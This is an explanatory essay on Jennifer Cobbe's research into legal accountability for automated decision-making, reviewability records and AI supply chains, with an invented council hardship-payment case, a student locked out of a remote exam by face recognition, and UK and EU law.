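# Jennifer Cobbe on accountability in AI supply chains and AI services

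## Jennifer Cobbe's career and approach to law and accountability

Jennifer Cobbe is a legal scholar at the University of Cambridge who studies how courts, regulators and others can hold organisations to account for automated systems. Such systems often have several makers. A company that adds face recognition to its app may rent the model from one firm and the storage from another. If the app misidentifies someone, it can be hard to say who owes that person an explanation. Cobbe has studied this problem in decisions by public bodies, on online platforms and among companies that sell access to AI models over a network. She has done most of this work with others, much of it with the computer scientist Jatinder Singh.

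### Career

Cobbe holds an LLM in law and governance and a PhD in law from Queen's University Belfast. Her PhD examined how companies and states use machine learning to watch people on the internet, and how this affects those people and society. Her 2018 article in the journal *Public Law* covered a related subject, the retention of communications data under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act.

Before joining the Cambridge law faculty, Cobbe was a Senior Research Associate in the Compliant and Accountable Systems group in the university's computer science department. The University of Cambridge now lists her as Associate Professor in Law and Technology. Older pages, including *Dr Jennifer Cobbe* from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy and one from the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law, still list her as Assistant Professor.

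Cobbe's years among computer scientists show in a publication record split about evenly between computing conferences and law journals. Those years also brought industry funding. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) acknowledge that Microsoft helped fund the group, and they also name Microsoft as one of the few companies on which AI increasingly depends.

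### Accountability as a mechanism

In everyday speech, an accountable official is one who is open, responsive and ready to admit mistakes. Mark Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement between two parties. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes an arrangement in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a developer might have to give a regulator information about a system, and the regulator might then fine the developer or require a design change.

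Cobbe and her co-authors use "accountability" in the mechanism sense. In this sense, the accountable actor has to be a person or an organisation, because software can't answer a regulator's questions or pay a fine. Engineers who think of accountability as a virtue tend to look for it in the software instead, and set out to build "accountable AI". Treating accountability as a mechanism also lets one check whether each part of the arrangement exists. A company that publishes a long report on its model is transparent, but it isn't accountable if nobody has the power to question the report. Cobbe's interest in reviewability comes from the same thinking. A decision process is reviewable if its records let a court, regulator or other reviewer assess it.

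O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) argue that the forum model is too narrow a picture of how people answer to one another. They add two settings: the "agora", which they regard as a primordial space of accountability, and the "bazaar", which grows out of ordinary exchange. Their criticism is reasonable for dealings between companies, since a supplier may worry more about losing a contract than about a regulator. But a person subject to an automated decision often has no contract with the firm that built the model and no business to take elsewhere, so a forum may be their only option.

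### Many hands

A forum needs an actor to question, but computing makes the actor hard to identify. Helen Nissenbaum (1996) gave the classic explanation in *Accountability in a computerized society*. Its best-known element is the many hands problem, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people helped to produce. Groups and companies write most software, often using components that others wrote.

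The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The programmer made serious mistakes, but Huff, in *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis*, warns that looking only at those mistakes would miss the inadequate and misleading testing of the machine, the maintenance problems at the treatment centres, and the gaps in what the US Food and Drug Administration required anyone to report. Each group could, with some justification, blame another.

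Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* recounts Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability: many hands, excusing failures as "bugs", blaming the computer, and claiming ownership of software without accepting liability for it. Cobbe and colleagues return to the last barrier. In the mid-1990s, software vendors demanded strong property rights in their programs but used their licences to disclaim responsibility for harm, even harm caused directly by a defect.

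The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* places Nissenbaum among the writers who think an exclusive focus on liability neglects answerability. A manufacturer can settle a claim without ever explaining what went wrong. Cobbe keeps this emphasis on explanation but shifts the focus from the many people inside a firm to algorithmic supply chains, in which several organisations linked by flows of data together produce, deploy and use an AI system.

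### Legal roles in data protection and hosting

European law already has ways of dividing responsibility between organisations, and Cobbe's arguments about AI companies turn on two of them.

Data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, classifies organisations by their role in handling personal data. A data controller decides why and how to use the data, and bears most of the legal duties. A data processor acts on a controller's instructions and has fewer duties. If an employer hires an outside firm to run its payroll, the firm is a processor and the employer remains the controller, because it decides what the salary records are for. Joint controllers decide why and how to use the data together, and must agree who performs which duty.

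The EU's Court of Justice has read "controller" broadly. In 2019 it held that Fashion ID, a clothes retailer whose website carried Facebook's "Like" button, could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. Cobbe and colleagues conclude from this line of cases that an organisation can be a controller because of its influence, even if it never has access to the data, but that its responsibility doesn't normally extend to the stages before or after the ones it influences. They also conclude that whether a company is a controller or a processor depends more on the facts than on the label in its contract.

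The hosting exemption belongs to another branch of EU law, which began with the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and continues in the Digital Services Act of 2022. It shields a service from liability for illegal material that it stores for its users, if the service does not know of the material and promptly removes or blocks it once it finds out. A court can still order the service to take something down. The exemption mattered a great deal to the growth of social media. According to Zodi (2024), platforms faced little regulation until the mid-2010s, and most counted as hosting services with no direct liability for the activity they carried.

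### The argument about the legal singularity

Rules like these look technical. Cobbe thinks no legal rule is neutral, and made the general case in a chapter on a rather different subject, *Legal Singularity and the Reflexivity of Law* (2020). (It is not a subject she encourages others to take up with her. Her Cambridge profile warns that she will ignore emails from prospective students who want to work on AI in legal practice.)

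The phrase "legal singularity" comes from Benjamin Alarie, a law professor and legal technology entrepreneur. In *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, the introduction to the book that contains Cobbe's chapter, Deakin and Markou (2020) describe the prediction that, as data grows and machines get better at drawing inferences from it, the law will eventually become "functionally complete". People might still dispute what happened, but once they agreed on the facts, the legal consequences would be clear. For example, a tax adviser today can know everything about a transaction and still be unsure how a court would treat it, but after the singularity the adviser could look up the answer.

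Cobbe starts from a much less flattering view of legal systems than some critics, who object because they admire the law as it is. Weber's article *Will the 'Legal Singularity' Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* (2020), for example, accepts that a perfectly predictable system would be more efficient in a narrow sense, but argues that it would undermine the rule of law.

As Deakin and Markou summarise the chapter, its first premise is that law is reflexive: it both reflects and shapes the society that makes it. For Cobbe, this means law can't be neutral, because it carries the assumptions and priorities of its time and the interests of the legislators, lawyers and judges who work on it. The second premise is that law has historically entrenched the power of capital, strengthened the wealthy and protected established interests, turning society's inequalities into rules. This doesn't follow from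 reflexivity alone, since a reflexive institution could also spread power more widely. Labour law and anti-discrimination law are at least partial counterexamples, and a reader who gives them more weight will find the rest of the argument less alarming.

Cobbe holds that algorithms are also reflexive, in that they shape society according to the goals of the people who design, deploy and use them. So anyone assessing a legal AI system should ask whose goals it serves.

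In one part of the chapter, Cobbe argues that algorithmic systems cannot replace lawyers and judges, and may never be able to, because they do not engage in legal reasoning and are not neutral arbiters. Her assessment of what machines can do dates from 2020, and language models have advanced enormously since then. She did not rest her whole argument on it, however, and said that criticism of technical limits does not address the structural questions.

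The other part addresses those questions using Michel Foucault's idea of governmentality, roughly the study of how ways of thinking make people and institutions governable. Advocates of legal AI describe law as slow, costly, complex and unpredictable. Cobbe observes that this description makes law look like a machine that needs tuning, and replaces values with statistical and economic measures. An engineer who accepts it will improve how well the law works without asking what the law does. The legal system will then probably get better at what it already does, including maintaining hierarchies and excluding people.

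So on this argument, computation does not remove law's reflexivity. The worry is that law goes on shaping society, perhaps more efficiently than before. In *Ex Machina Lex*, another chapter in the same book, Markou and Deakin argue by contrast that machine learning cannot accommodate the reflexivity of legal knowledge or the incompleteness of legal rules. Their example is the line between employees and independent contractors, which economic and political pressures have moved over time. An automated classifier would conceal the political choices involved.

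The example also supports Cobbe's argument. Suppose courts have treated some group of casual workers as contractors for decades, without sick pay or protection from dismissal. A system that learned from those rulings could apply them instantly, cheaply and with perfect consistency. Every worker would get a clear answer, but they would still be classed as contractors.

### The case for computable law

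Alarie and Abdi Aidid replied to Cobbe and other critics in their book *The Legal Singularity* (2023). Markou describes the reply in detail in *Engineered Autopoiesis* (2026), but his account is hardly neutral, since he co-edited the volume that included Cobbe's chapter.

According to Markou, Aidid and Alarie place Cobbe among critics who believe that legal reasoning has an essence that computers cannot capture. They respond that computational law, like any other legal reasoning, works with established rules and facts. They find the appeal to law's depth and subtlety elitist because it treats judges and lawyers as the only people who can decipher the rules. They also cite research on US federal courts in which human reasoning produced predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour.

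Much of this doesn't apply to Cobbe, because her main argument doesn't depend on a hidden essence. The point about shared materials even supports her argument, since a system built from existing rules will carry existing inequalities. The evidence of injustice in the courts supports her second premise.

Aidid and Alarie make a better argument in their positive case, which is that uncertainty is itself a source of injustice. They say it puts legal advice beyond the reach of ordinary people, lets powerful parties exploit unclear rules, and makes results depend more on wealth than on the merits. If that is right, cheap and reliable answers would help the weaker party most. A tenant who now gives up a good claim against a landlord because a lawyer costs too much would be better off.

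I think the disagreement comes down to where legal inequality comes from.

A tenant with no legal claim gains nothing from finding that out sooner. Both kinds of inequality exist, and neither side has measured which is larger. Aidid and Alarie report that their models predict outcomes under one US tax doctrine with more than ninety per cent accuracy, but accuracy doesn't show who benefits. Markou's further doubt is that control over such systems would depend on procurement deals, vendor relationships and data partnerships, to which ordinary people have even less access than to courts.

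### Law as a maker of markets

In her Cambridge profile, Cobbe names a particular interest in "law's constitutive role in informational capitalism", meaning an economy in which companies profit from controlling data and information. "Constitutive" here means that law helps to create these markets as well as policing them. Cobbe rejects the familiar account in which technology companies grow up in a legal vacuum and are only later restrained by law.

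The American legal scholar Julie Cohen has made a similar case about personal data. In the LPE Project's *Technology, Political Economy, and the Roles of Law*, she describes how Facebook and other companies worked to establish a privilege to take the data they collect, while the people it was about had no right to stop them. The data became something like a new public domain of raw material that companies could take.

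Cobbe and colleagues apply the idea to companies that provide AI and cloud services. They argue that these providers have built their market position partly on economies of scale and partly on favourable law, including intellectual property, intermediary liability and data protection. Intellectual property could help by letting a company keep control of a model while charging others to use it. The hosting exemption lets a service take in material from millions of users without checking it all first. Data protection law is meant to restrain the use of data, but even it places lighter duties on a company that can pass as a processor. The software vendors Nissenbaum described did something similar in the 1990s with property rights and disclaimers.

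Put very generally, the claim is close to a truism, because every market depends on property and contract. It is more informative when it concerns a particular rule that legislators could have written differently. Law is also only part of the explanation. Cobbe and colleagues stress that few organisations have the data, expertise and computing power to build advanced models, and they don't try to estimate how much of a provider's position is due to legal rules. But if the rules account for even a fair part of it, legislators can change the exemptions and role definitions that already benefit the companies, as well as add new duties.

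## Automated decisions by public bodies and the records needed to review them

Judicial review already provides a forum for challenging automated decisions by public bodies. A court examines whether the body acted lawfully. English judges developed the rules with human officials in mind, and it was unclear how they would apply to machine learning. Cobbe wrote *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019) as a starting point for the judges and lawyers who would have to decide this. The article goes through the grounds on which a court can overturn a decision, and an invented case helps to show how useful each ground is.

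### A refused claim

Suppose a woman called Ruth asks her council for a hardship payment because she can't pay her rent. The council uses a model bought from a private firm to score each claim from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be fraudulent or mistaken. Staff have instructions to refuse any claim that scores above 70. Ruth's claim scores 82. An officer looks at the screen for forty seconds and clicks "refuse". The only reason given in Ruth's letter is that she did not meet the criteria.

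Ruth changed address four times in two years because she was moving between refuges to escape a violent partner. She doesn't know that the model counted these moves against her, or that the council's file wrongly lists a second adult at her flat.

Many national benefits carry a right of appeal to a tribunal, which can decide the facts afresh. If this payment doesn't, judicial review is Ruth's main route to court. With a few exceptions, such as discrimination, courts look only at how the council reached its decision, so the judge won't decide whether Ruth deserved the money.

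### How far the existing grounds reach

Because Parliament gave the power to the council, the council may take advice but must make the decision itself. Cobbe cites two cinema cases on this point. In 1921 a court struck down a council's condition that cinemas show only films passed by the British Board of Film Censors, because the council had handed its decision to the Board. In 1925 a very similar condition survived because that council had kept the power to make exceptions. If the same reasoning applies to the model, Ruth's claim depends on whether officers ever depart from the score. If they never do, she has a strong argument, but she can't prove that from one refusal letter. The argument is weaker for national social security, since the Social Security Act 1998 expressly lets a computer make decisions if an official is responsible for its operation.

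The cut-off at 70 raises a related problem, because a public body may adopt a policy but must not apply it rigidly. In *British Oxygen*, the House of Lords let a ministry refuse grants for any item costing less than £25, provided that it would still listen to anyone with something new to say. Nobody asked Ruth about her circumstances, though she had plenty to say. Her case is stronger if the council's published policy promises to consider each applicant's circumstances. In *Lumba* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by applying a secret policy that contradicted its published one. Ruth can make these arguments only if somebody tells her that the cut-off exists.

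Relevance is the ground of review that best suits machine learning. Decision-makers must consider everything relevant, ignore everything irrelevant and get the relevant facts right. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Singh (2021) explain that this rule can apply to how a model is trained as well as how it is used. A reviewer can examine the factors its designer chose, the training data, the data entered for a particular claim and the output that an official relied on, without understanding the mathematics. Ruth has two good arguments here. The second adult is a factual error, and frequent moves may well predict mistakes in past claims without having any bearing on whether she can pay her rent. The council is entitled to screen for fraud, but a high score is a reason to investigate a claim, and nobody investigated hers.

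Discrimination is harder to prove. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice can be unlawful if it puts women at a particular disadvantage and the council can't justify it. A score that penalises moves between refuges probably disadvantages women in this way, but Ruth would need refusal rates for women and men to show it.

Ruth's most natural request is for reasons, but her legal claim to them is weak. English administrative law has no general duty to give reasons, though courts require them in some cases. Life prisoners won the right to know why the Home Secretary had set their minimum terms (*Doody*, 1993). A dental institute that lost money through a poor research rating did not get reasons, because the court treated the rating as a matter of academic judgement. A council could try to argue that a model's score is also a matter of judgement. But refusing to give reasons carries some risk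 for the council, because if all the known facts point towards paying Ruth, a court may infer that it had no good reason to refuse.

Irrationality is the ground of review that helps the claimant least, because it requires a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable body could have made it. A cut-off can be sensible across thousands of claims and still be wrong for hers.

### The missing evidence

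Ruth therefore has several arguable grounds but almost no evidence. She needs a judge's permission to bring her claim, which requires an arguable case, and she must normally apply within three months. Public bodies owe the court a duty of candour, so they must disclose relevant facts even when those facts damage their case. But a council can't disclose records that were never made, and it may not have information that its supplier holds. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rent subsidies, because a third party owned the system and claimed intellectual property in it.

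Ruth's position is probably not unusual. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) counts at least 55 automated systems that the UK government has used, many of them poorly understood. It proposes making algorithmic audits part of the duty of candour.

Missing information can also count against the public body. In *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to the use of live face recognition by South Wales Police, the manufacturer refused for commercial reasons to reveal details of its training data. The Court of Appeal found this understandable but still ruled that the police had failed in their own duty to consider equality, because they had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. Ruth could make the same argument against the council if it never tested its model. This may be her best argument, because the absence of a record would help to prove her case.

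Problems with an automated decision can begin when a council decides to buy the model. *Centering the Law in the Digital State* (Cobbe, Seng Ah Lee and colleagues, 2020) argues that public bodies have turned to automation for efficiency and savings, and that the rule of law and the principles of good government are being lost in the process. The paper adds a criticism of public bodies' priorities to the 2019 article's account of remedies. A council that considers only how many staff hours a model will save can end up with a cheap, quick system that makes thousands of unlawful decisions. Judicial review would then correct those decisions one claimant at a time, and only if claimants came forward.

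### Reviewability

Cobbe and Singh (2020), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, proposed dealing with the evidence problem in advance by designing decision processes so that they can be reviewed from their records. They offered this as an alternative to explaining individual models, which was the aim of much research at the time. Lee joined them for the fuller 2021 version, which has the same main title and extends the idea to private companies. The three want companies to borrow only public law's habit of looking at the whole process, not its standards.

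Explaining the model is not enough. Suppose Ruth received a perfect explanation, which showed that her changes of address added 31 points to her score. That would help her argument on relevance a good deal, but she still wouldn't learn about the instruction to refuse everything above 70, the officer's forty seconds or the lack of any equality check. Cobbe and colleagues point out that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose people chose for it or the assumptions they made when using it. They also object to making people understand and challenge models that they had no real choice about. Some evidence is missing because of what they call "unwitting opacity", where staff don't record something because it never occurs to them that anyone will need it.

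The framework has four stages, divided into twelve steps:

- Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and procurement.
- Model building covers collecting data, preparing it, training and testing.
- Decision-making covers deployment, use and the consequences of each decision.
- Investigation covers audit and disclosure.

At each step, the organisation works out who may have to explain what, and to whom, and keeps the records needed for those explanations. Managers have the most to explain when the system is commissioned, developers while they build the model, and managers and users once it is making decisions. Records of use must show what staff actually did, because they may not have followed the manual.

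Applied to Ruth's claim, the framework would produce something like this:

| Stage | Records the council would need | What Ruth's lawyer could test |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why the council wanted a model and what it was meant to predict; legal advice; data protection and equality assessments; a contract with a right to audit the supplier | Whether the council used its power for a proper purpose and considered equality |
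| Model building | Where the past claims came from; what counted as a "mistaken" claim; why address changes became an input; error rates by sex and disability | Relevance; indirect discrimination |
| Decision-making | Ruth's data, score and model version; what the officer saw and did, and for how long; the cut-off instruction; how often officers depart from the score; the refusal letter | Delegation; blind use of a policy; factual error |
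| Investigation | Audit findings and what the council did about them; who viewed or changed the records; what the council disclosed, and when | Whether the council knew of the fault; whether the records are reliable |

Some of these records require a council to make a choice that it might prefer to leave vague. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of an American tool for predicting reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool rated black defendants as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white defendants. Its developers replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at broadly the same rate whatever their race. In practice no tool can satisfy both ideas of fairness, so somebody has to choose between them, and the record should show what they chose and why.

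Cobbe and her co-authors want records to be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever will review them. They don't want organisations to record everything, since a reviewer can miss the important page among ten thousand others. Records also create privacy risks, since a log containing the addresses of Ruth's refuges could put her in danger if it leaked.

Lord Sales (2023), a Supreme Court judge, observed in his lecture *Information Law and Automated Governance* that programmers can make automated processes leave a good audit trail. In that respect, a well-built system's decisions could be easier to review than a human official's, because officials rarely record how long they thought about a claim.

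The framework's weak point is that the organisation responsible for the system decides which records are appropriate. A council has an obvious reason not to count how rarely its officers disagree with the model's output. Cobbe and colleagues see a role for regulators in defining what reviewability requires, and they concede that transparency is of limited use without real means of control. Making a reluctant council comply would probably take a compulsory minimum list of records, or courts willing to count missing records against the body that should have kept them.

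### Accountability capture

Even a willing council may find that keeping records changes the work. Suppose it tells officers to type a reason whenever they overrule the model. Agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes five minutes, so officers with a long queue will disagree less often. A record meant to show human judgement has then reduced it. (Asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements too would remove some of the incentive.)

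In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues examine side effects of this kind. They build on Philip Agre, who in 1993 described how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. In Agre's account, an organisation breaks an activity into units, sets rules for combining them, gets staff to work that way, installs the means of tracking and then analyses the results. Chappidi and colleagues apply this account to records kept for accountability, and call the rearrangement and its effects "accountability capture".

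They used Prolific, an online recruitment platform, to screen 400 working professionals with software experience, then invited those who reported using or managing algorithmic systems to take a survey until they had 100 complete responses. The respondents came from 21 countries and many sectors, and most had five years' experience or less. The survey combined multiple-choice questions with optional comments.

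Record-keeping was very common. Systems recorded information automatically in 87% of the organisations, and 47% kept some records by hand. Of the 100 respondents, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Some respondents (22%) said that employees had changed their behaviour, in many cases by documenting things more carefully. But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people who altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

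Almost half of the respondents (47%) said that their organisations also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some described colleagues who had become depressed or less active. While 41% said that their organisations recorded information about users, only 9% said the same about other people affected by a system's results. Ruth is in the second group, so an organisation could keep many records and still have few that would help her.

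The survey's hundred respondents were self-selected and mostly junior, so it can't establish how common any of this is, especially in public bodies. It also had no comparison group and doesn't isolate the effect of accountability to outsiders. The most common reason for keeping records was to monitor or improve the system (74%), and only 31% cited legal or regulatory compliance. The concept of capture is also very loose, since the authors count both careful compliance and evasion as signs of it.

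The story about the bulk edits is more useful than the percentages because it describes a specific way records can be inadequate for an audit. The 2021 framework already has a partial solution, which is to log every operation on the records and protect their integrity. These measures would detect the bulk edits, but not an officer who types "reviewed, no concerns" on every claim.

### UK rules on automated decisions

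Data protection law gives Ruth a second way to challenge the decision. Under the old rule, an organisation could not make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects solely by automated means unless a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent allowed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule, and ministers brought the new version into force on 5 February 2026 through the Act's Commencement No. 6 Regulations (2026), which keep the old safeguards for earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

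In most cases, a public body may now automate a significant decision completely. As safeguards, it must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for "special category" data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A body that uses such data needs either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a basis in contract or law. If Ruth's score used data about a disability, for example, the council would have to meet one of those conditions. Police and other law enforcement bodies have parallel rules, but they can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if they promptly reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement.

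The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected to the clause while the Act was still a bill. It told Parliament that, except where special category data were involved, the clause removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. It also warned that Parliament might miss the chance to improve the safeguards.

These safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, and the council will argue that its officer was. The Act requires anyone assessing that involvement to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which here means the automated assessment of Ruth. The officer took forty seconds and had a standing instruction to refuse, which suggests that the officer added very little. But to prove this, Ruth needs the same logs she needed for her argument about delegation. If the council kept none, her best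 reply is that data protection law requires a controller to demonstrate its own compliance.

Ruth might also argue that the score was itself the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, where the recipient of a score relied on it heavily. UK courts may take account of that ruling but do not have to follow it.

Even if Ruth wins this argument, the safeguards don't expressly include a record of how the council reached its decision. "Information" about the decision might be a full log or one paragraph in a letter. With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State can make regulations that add to the safeguards or specify kinds of case that do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. A future regulation could therefore settle whether the officer's involvement in Ruth's case was meaningful without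 anyone examining what the officer did.

From 31 March to 29 May, the ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about the new rules. The law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making* reports that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning and explains, with examples, when the rules apply. But on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. For the first nine months of the new rules, councils had to judge for themselves how much an officer must do for human involvement to be meaningful.

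## How AI supply chains spread responsibility and hide it

The council that refused Ruth's hardship payment could keep perfect records of its own conduct and still know little about where her score came from. The firm that sold the council the model may have rented part of the technology from a larger company, which may have paid a contractor abroad to label the training data. In their 2023 paper on algorithmic supply chains, Cobbe and colleagues argue that research on accountability has mostly looked at one organisation at a time. They say reviewability, the framework Cobbe helped design, is one of the tools with this limit.

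### Exam monitoring built on Amazon's face recognition

One chain they mention involves proctoring software, which universities buy to monitor students taking exams at home. Some of this software repackages Amazon's face recognition service.

A lawsuit against Amazon involves one such chain. According to Law Street Media's *Amazon's Bid to Stay Facial Recognition Technology Suit Rejected*, a student took remote exams at two Illinois colleges that used software from ProctorU. She had to submit pictures of herself and her identity document. ProctorU used Rekognition, an Amazon service that lets other companies add face recognition to their products.

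Suppose software of this kind fails to match a student's face to her identity card and locks her out of an exam. Amazon trained the model and runs it on its own computers. The proctoring company decided how close a match had to be, and the college decided that a failed match meant no exam. Each decision might look sensible by itself, and the three organisations never had to agree on the result. Amazon may not know that the college is involved.

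Companies in the chain also depend on one another to very different degrees. The proctoring company can't sell its product without face recognition, while Amazon would lose little if one customer left. Cobbe and colleagues trace the big providers' power to this imbalance. That power lets a provider offer standard contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim responsibility for what customers do with it.

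Errors also pass down the chain. If a face recognition model performs poorly on some groups of people, so does every product built on it. The proctoring company may learn of the problem only when students complain, and it can't inspect the model to find the cause.

In *AI Supply Chains* (2025), Hopkins, Cen and colleagues studied effects like these with mathematics and experiments. They represent a chain as a graph, in which each node is a model or dataset and each arrow shows that someone used one to make another. In one case study, the developer of a hiring tool must explain the tool's predictions but can't probe the suppliers' models, and so has to build on the suppliers' explanations. The explanations became less faithful as the chain grew longer and wider. In the other case study, developers adapt base models for new purposes. When the maker of the base model had applied certain definitions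 of fairness, these developers faced different trade-offs between fairness and performance, so even a well-meant choice upstream can limit what others can do later.

The first result is more worrying for the student. If the college asks the proctoring company why the match failed, and the company asks Amazon, she may get a wrong explanation even though everyone answered in good faith.

The chain can also change from one use to the next. A clear match might end the check, while an uncertain one might go to a human reviewer at another firm. That firm would join the student's chain only when the match for her face is uncertain, so a diagram that the college drew when it bought the software might leave the firm out. Cobbe and her co-authors acknowledge that commercial relationships are steadier than data flows. The proctoring company, for example, will probably use the same face recognition service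 tomorrow.

### Consolidation and regulatory arbitrage

Cobbe and colleagues describe Amazon, Microsoft and Google as "systemically important" because the three companies appear in many AI supply chains, often at several points in the same one. In a college exam, for example, Amazon could supply the face recognition, store the recordings and host the college's website. These companies own data centres as well as models, and can use data from paying customers to improve the models. Smaller AI companies usually rent computing power from one of the three.

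The paper's example of such a tenant was OpenAI, but its account of the company is out of date. In 2023 the authors wrote that OpenAI exclusively used Microsoft's Azure cloud and that customers could reach its commercial services only through Azure. The second claim was too strong even then, since OpenAI also sold access directly. The exclusivity has since ended. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement to use Amazon's cloud, though adding Amazon to Microsoft is hardly evidence against consolidation. OpenAI has also rented capacity from Oracle and CoreWeave, so a list of the important infrastructure companies should now include more than three.

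The clearest recent evidence of systemic importance is the 15-hour outage at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025) reports that it disrupted at least hundreds of companies, including Robinhood and Salesforce. The customers could often do little about it.

Even the largest providers outsource some work, particularly the cleaning and labelling of training data. Cobbe and her co-authors attribute some of this outsourcing to regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to a country whose laws make it cheaper or less risky. Weaker privacy law reduces the legal risk of handling personal data, and weaker labour law reduces labour costs. Cheap water and energy can similarly attract data centres. Some laws, including the EU's data protection rules, are meant to apply abroad, but regulators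 find it hard to enforce them there.

Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* describes a study by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, that counted 18 suppliers of data work for Amazon alone. One of them, Appen, worked for every large technology company in the study except Google, which had ended its contract after data workers in the United States demanded a rise from $10 to $14 an hour. Since those workers were American, differences between countries' laws can't be the only reason for outsourcing. Outsourcing within the same country can also distance a company from its workforce.

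### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a given actor cannot see who is involved or what they do. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with. In Hopkins and colleagues' mathematical version of the idea, a developer knows only the components within *m* steps of its own and cannot see interactions further away. For instance, a developer might adapt a base model using a new dataset without knowing that the dataset came partly from the model's original training data. The adapted model could then be overconfident about whatever appears in both, and the developer would have no reason to check.

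The horizon is the basis for the 2023 paper's most important argument, a criticism of risk assessment. Many laws and policies require somebody to identify and reduce an AI system's risks before it harms anyone. To do this properly, an assessor needs to know how the developers made the system and where and why people will use it. Amazon knows how it trained its face recognition model, but it can't anticipate every use by every customer. A college whose students sit exams in badly lit bedrooms knows about those conditions, but not whose faces were in the training data. The proctoring company knows a little about both the model and its use. Even if one of them gathered enough information, it might lack the control to act on it, and the provider could update the model the following week. The authors conclude that in many cases nobody can reliably assess or reduce the risks, so risk management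 is arguably the wrong approach.

This argument goes too far for some risks. The college could ask two hundred volunteers to try the software in their own rooms and count how often it rejected them. Even if the college knew nothing about the training data, it would learn whether the software failed more often for students with darker skin. The test wouldn't reveal the cause, and an update could make the results obsolete, but they might be enough to stop the college from buying the product. The argument is much stronger for small customers that can't afford such tests, and for services that change often.

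A provider also does not always need to see its users to protect them. In the exam-monitoring lawsuit, students relied on an Illinois law that requires companies to give notice and obtain consent before collecting biometric data, such as the measurements of a face. Amazon replied that it had no direct contact with the students and that its terms already required its customers to provide any legally required notices and obtain any required consents. In July 2023 a federal court refused to dismiss the case. As Biometric Update's *Key takeaways from recent BIPA biometric technology vendor decision* explains, the court noted that Amazon could program Rekognition not to run until a student had received notice and given consent, if necessary through the customer's interface. The ruling was preliminary and did not establish that Amazon had broken the law, but it suggests that control over a service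 can matter more than knowing who is using it.

Amazon defended itself more successfully in another case that year by pointing to its distance from the use of its product. Cynthia Redd had scanned her face for Wonolo, a temporary staffing firm that used the scan to verify her identity and track her hours. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon immune to BIPA this time, biometric privacy suit filed against PimEyes*, Amazon argued that it could not be sued in Illinois because it did not operate there and another company had deployed its product. The court dismissed Redd's claim.

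### Tracing data and suppliers

The 2023 paper's authors acknowledge that they offer no concrete technical or organisational remedy. They list some measures that could widen the horizon, such as requiring AI providers to check who their customers are, as banks do. Amazon would then learn more about the proctoring company but little about the colleges. EU law also gives people a right to learn who has received their personal data. But an organisation that doesn't know the recipients' names can give only general categories, such as "technology suppliers".

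In an earlier and more ambitious proposal, *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) suggested keeping records of how data moved between systems and what decisions and actions followed. They compare this to how manufacturers track parts through a physical supply chain. For the student who missed her exam, such a record might show that her photograph went from her laptop to the proctoring company and then to a particular version of Amazon's model. It might also show that the model returned a similarity score of 78, that the company required 80, and that the college's rule then locked her out. An investigator would know whom to question and could start by asking why the company required 80.

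There are two main ways to produce these records:

- With "disclosed" provenance, programmers write instructions into an application about what to record. They can choose what is useful, but the application will miss anything they didn't think of.
- With "observed" provenance, the operating system or cloud platform records data flows automatically. It misses less within its own environment, but it can produce an enormous volume of records.

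A person has to record some facts, such as what an employee intended. Singh and his co-authors therefore expect a working system to combine several methods and to use a common format, so that companies can understand each other's records.

Software could also use the records to prevent harm. It could stop a model from processing data from a source very different from that of its training data, or warn users when a social media company starts sending their data to a new advertising network.

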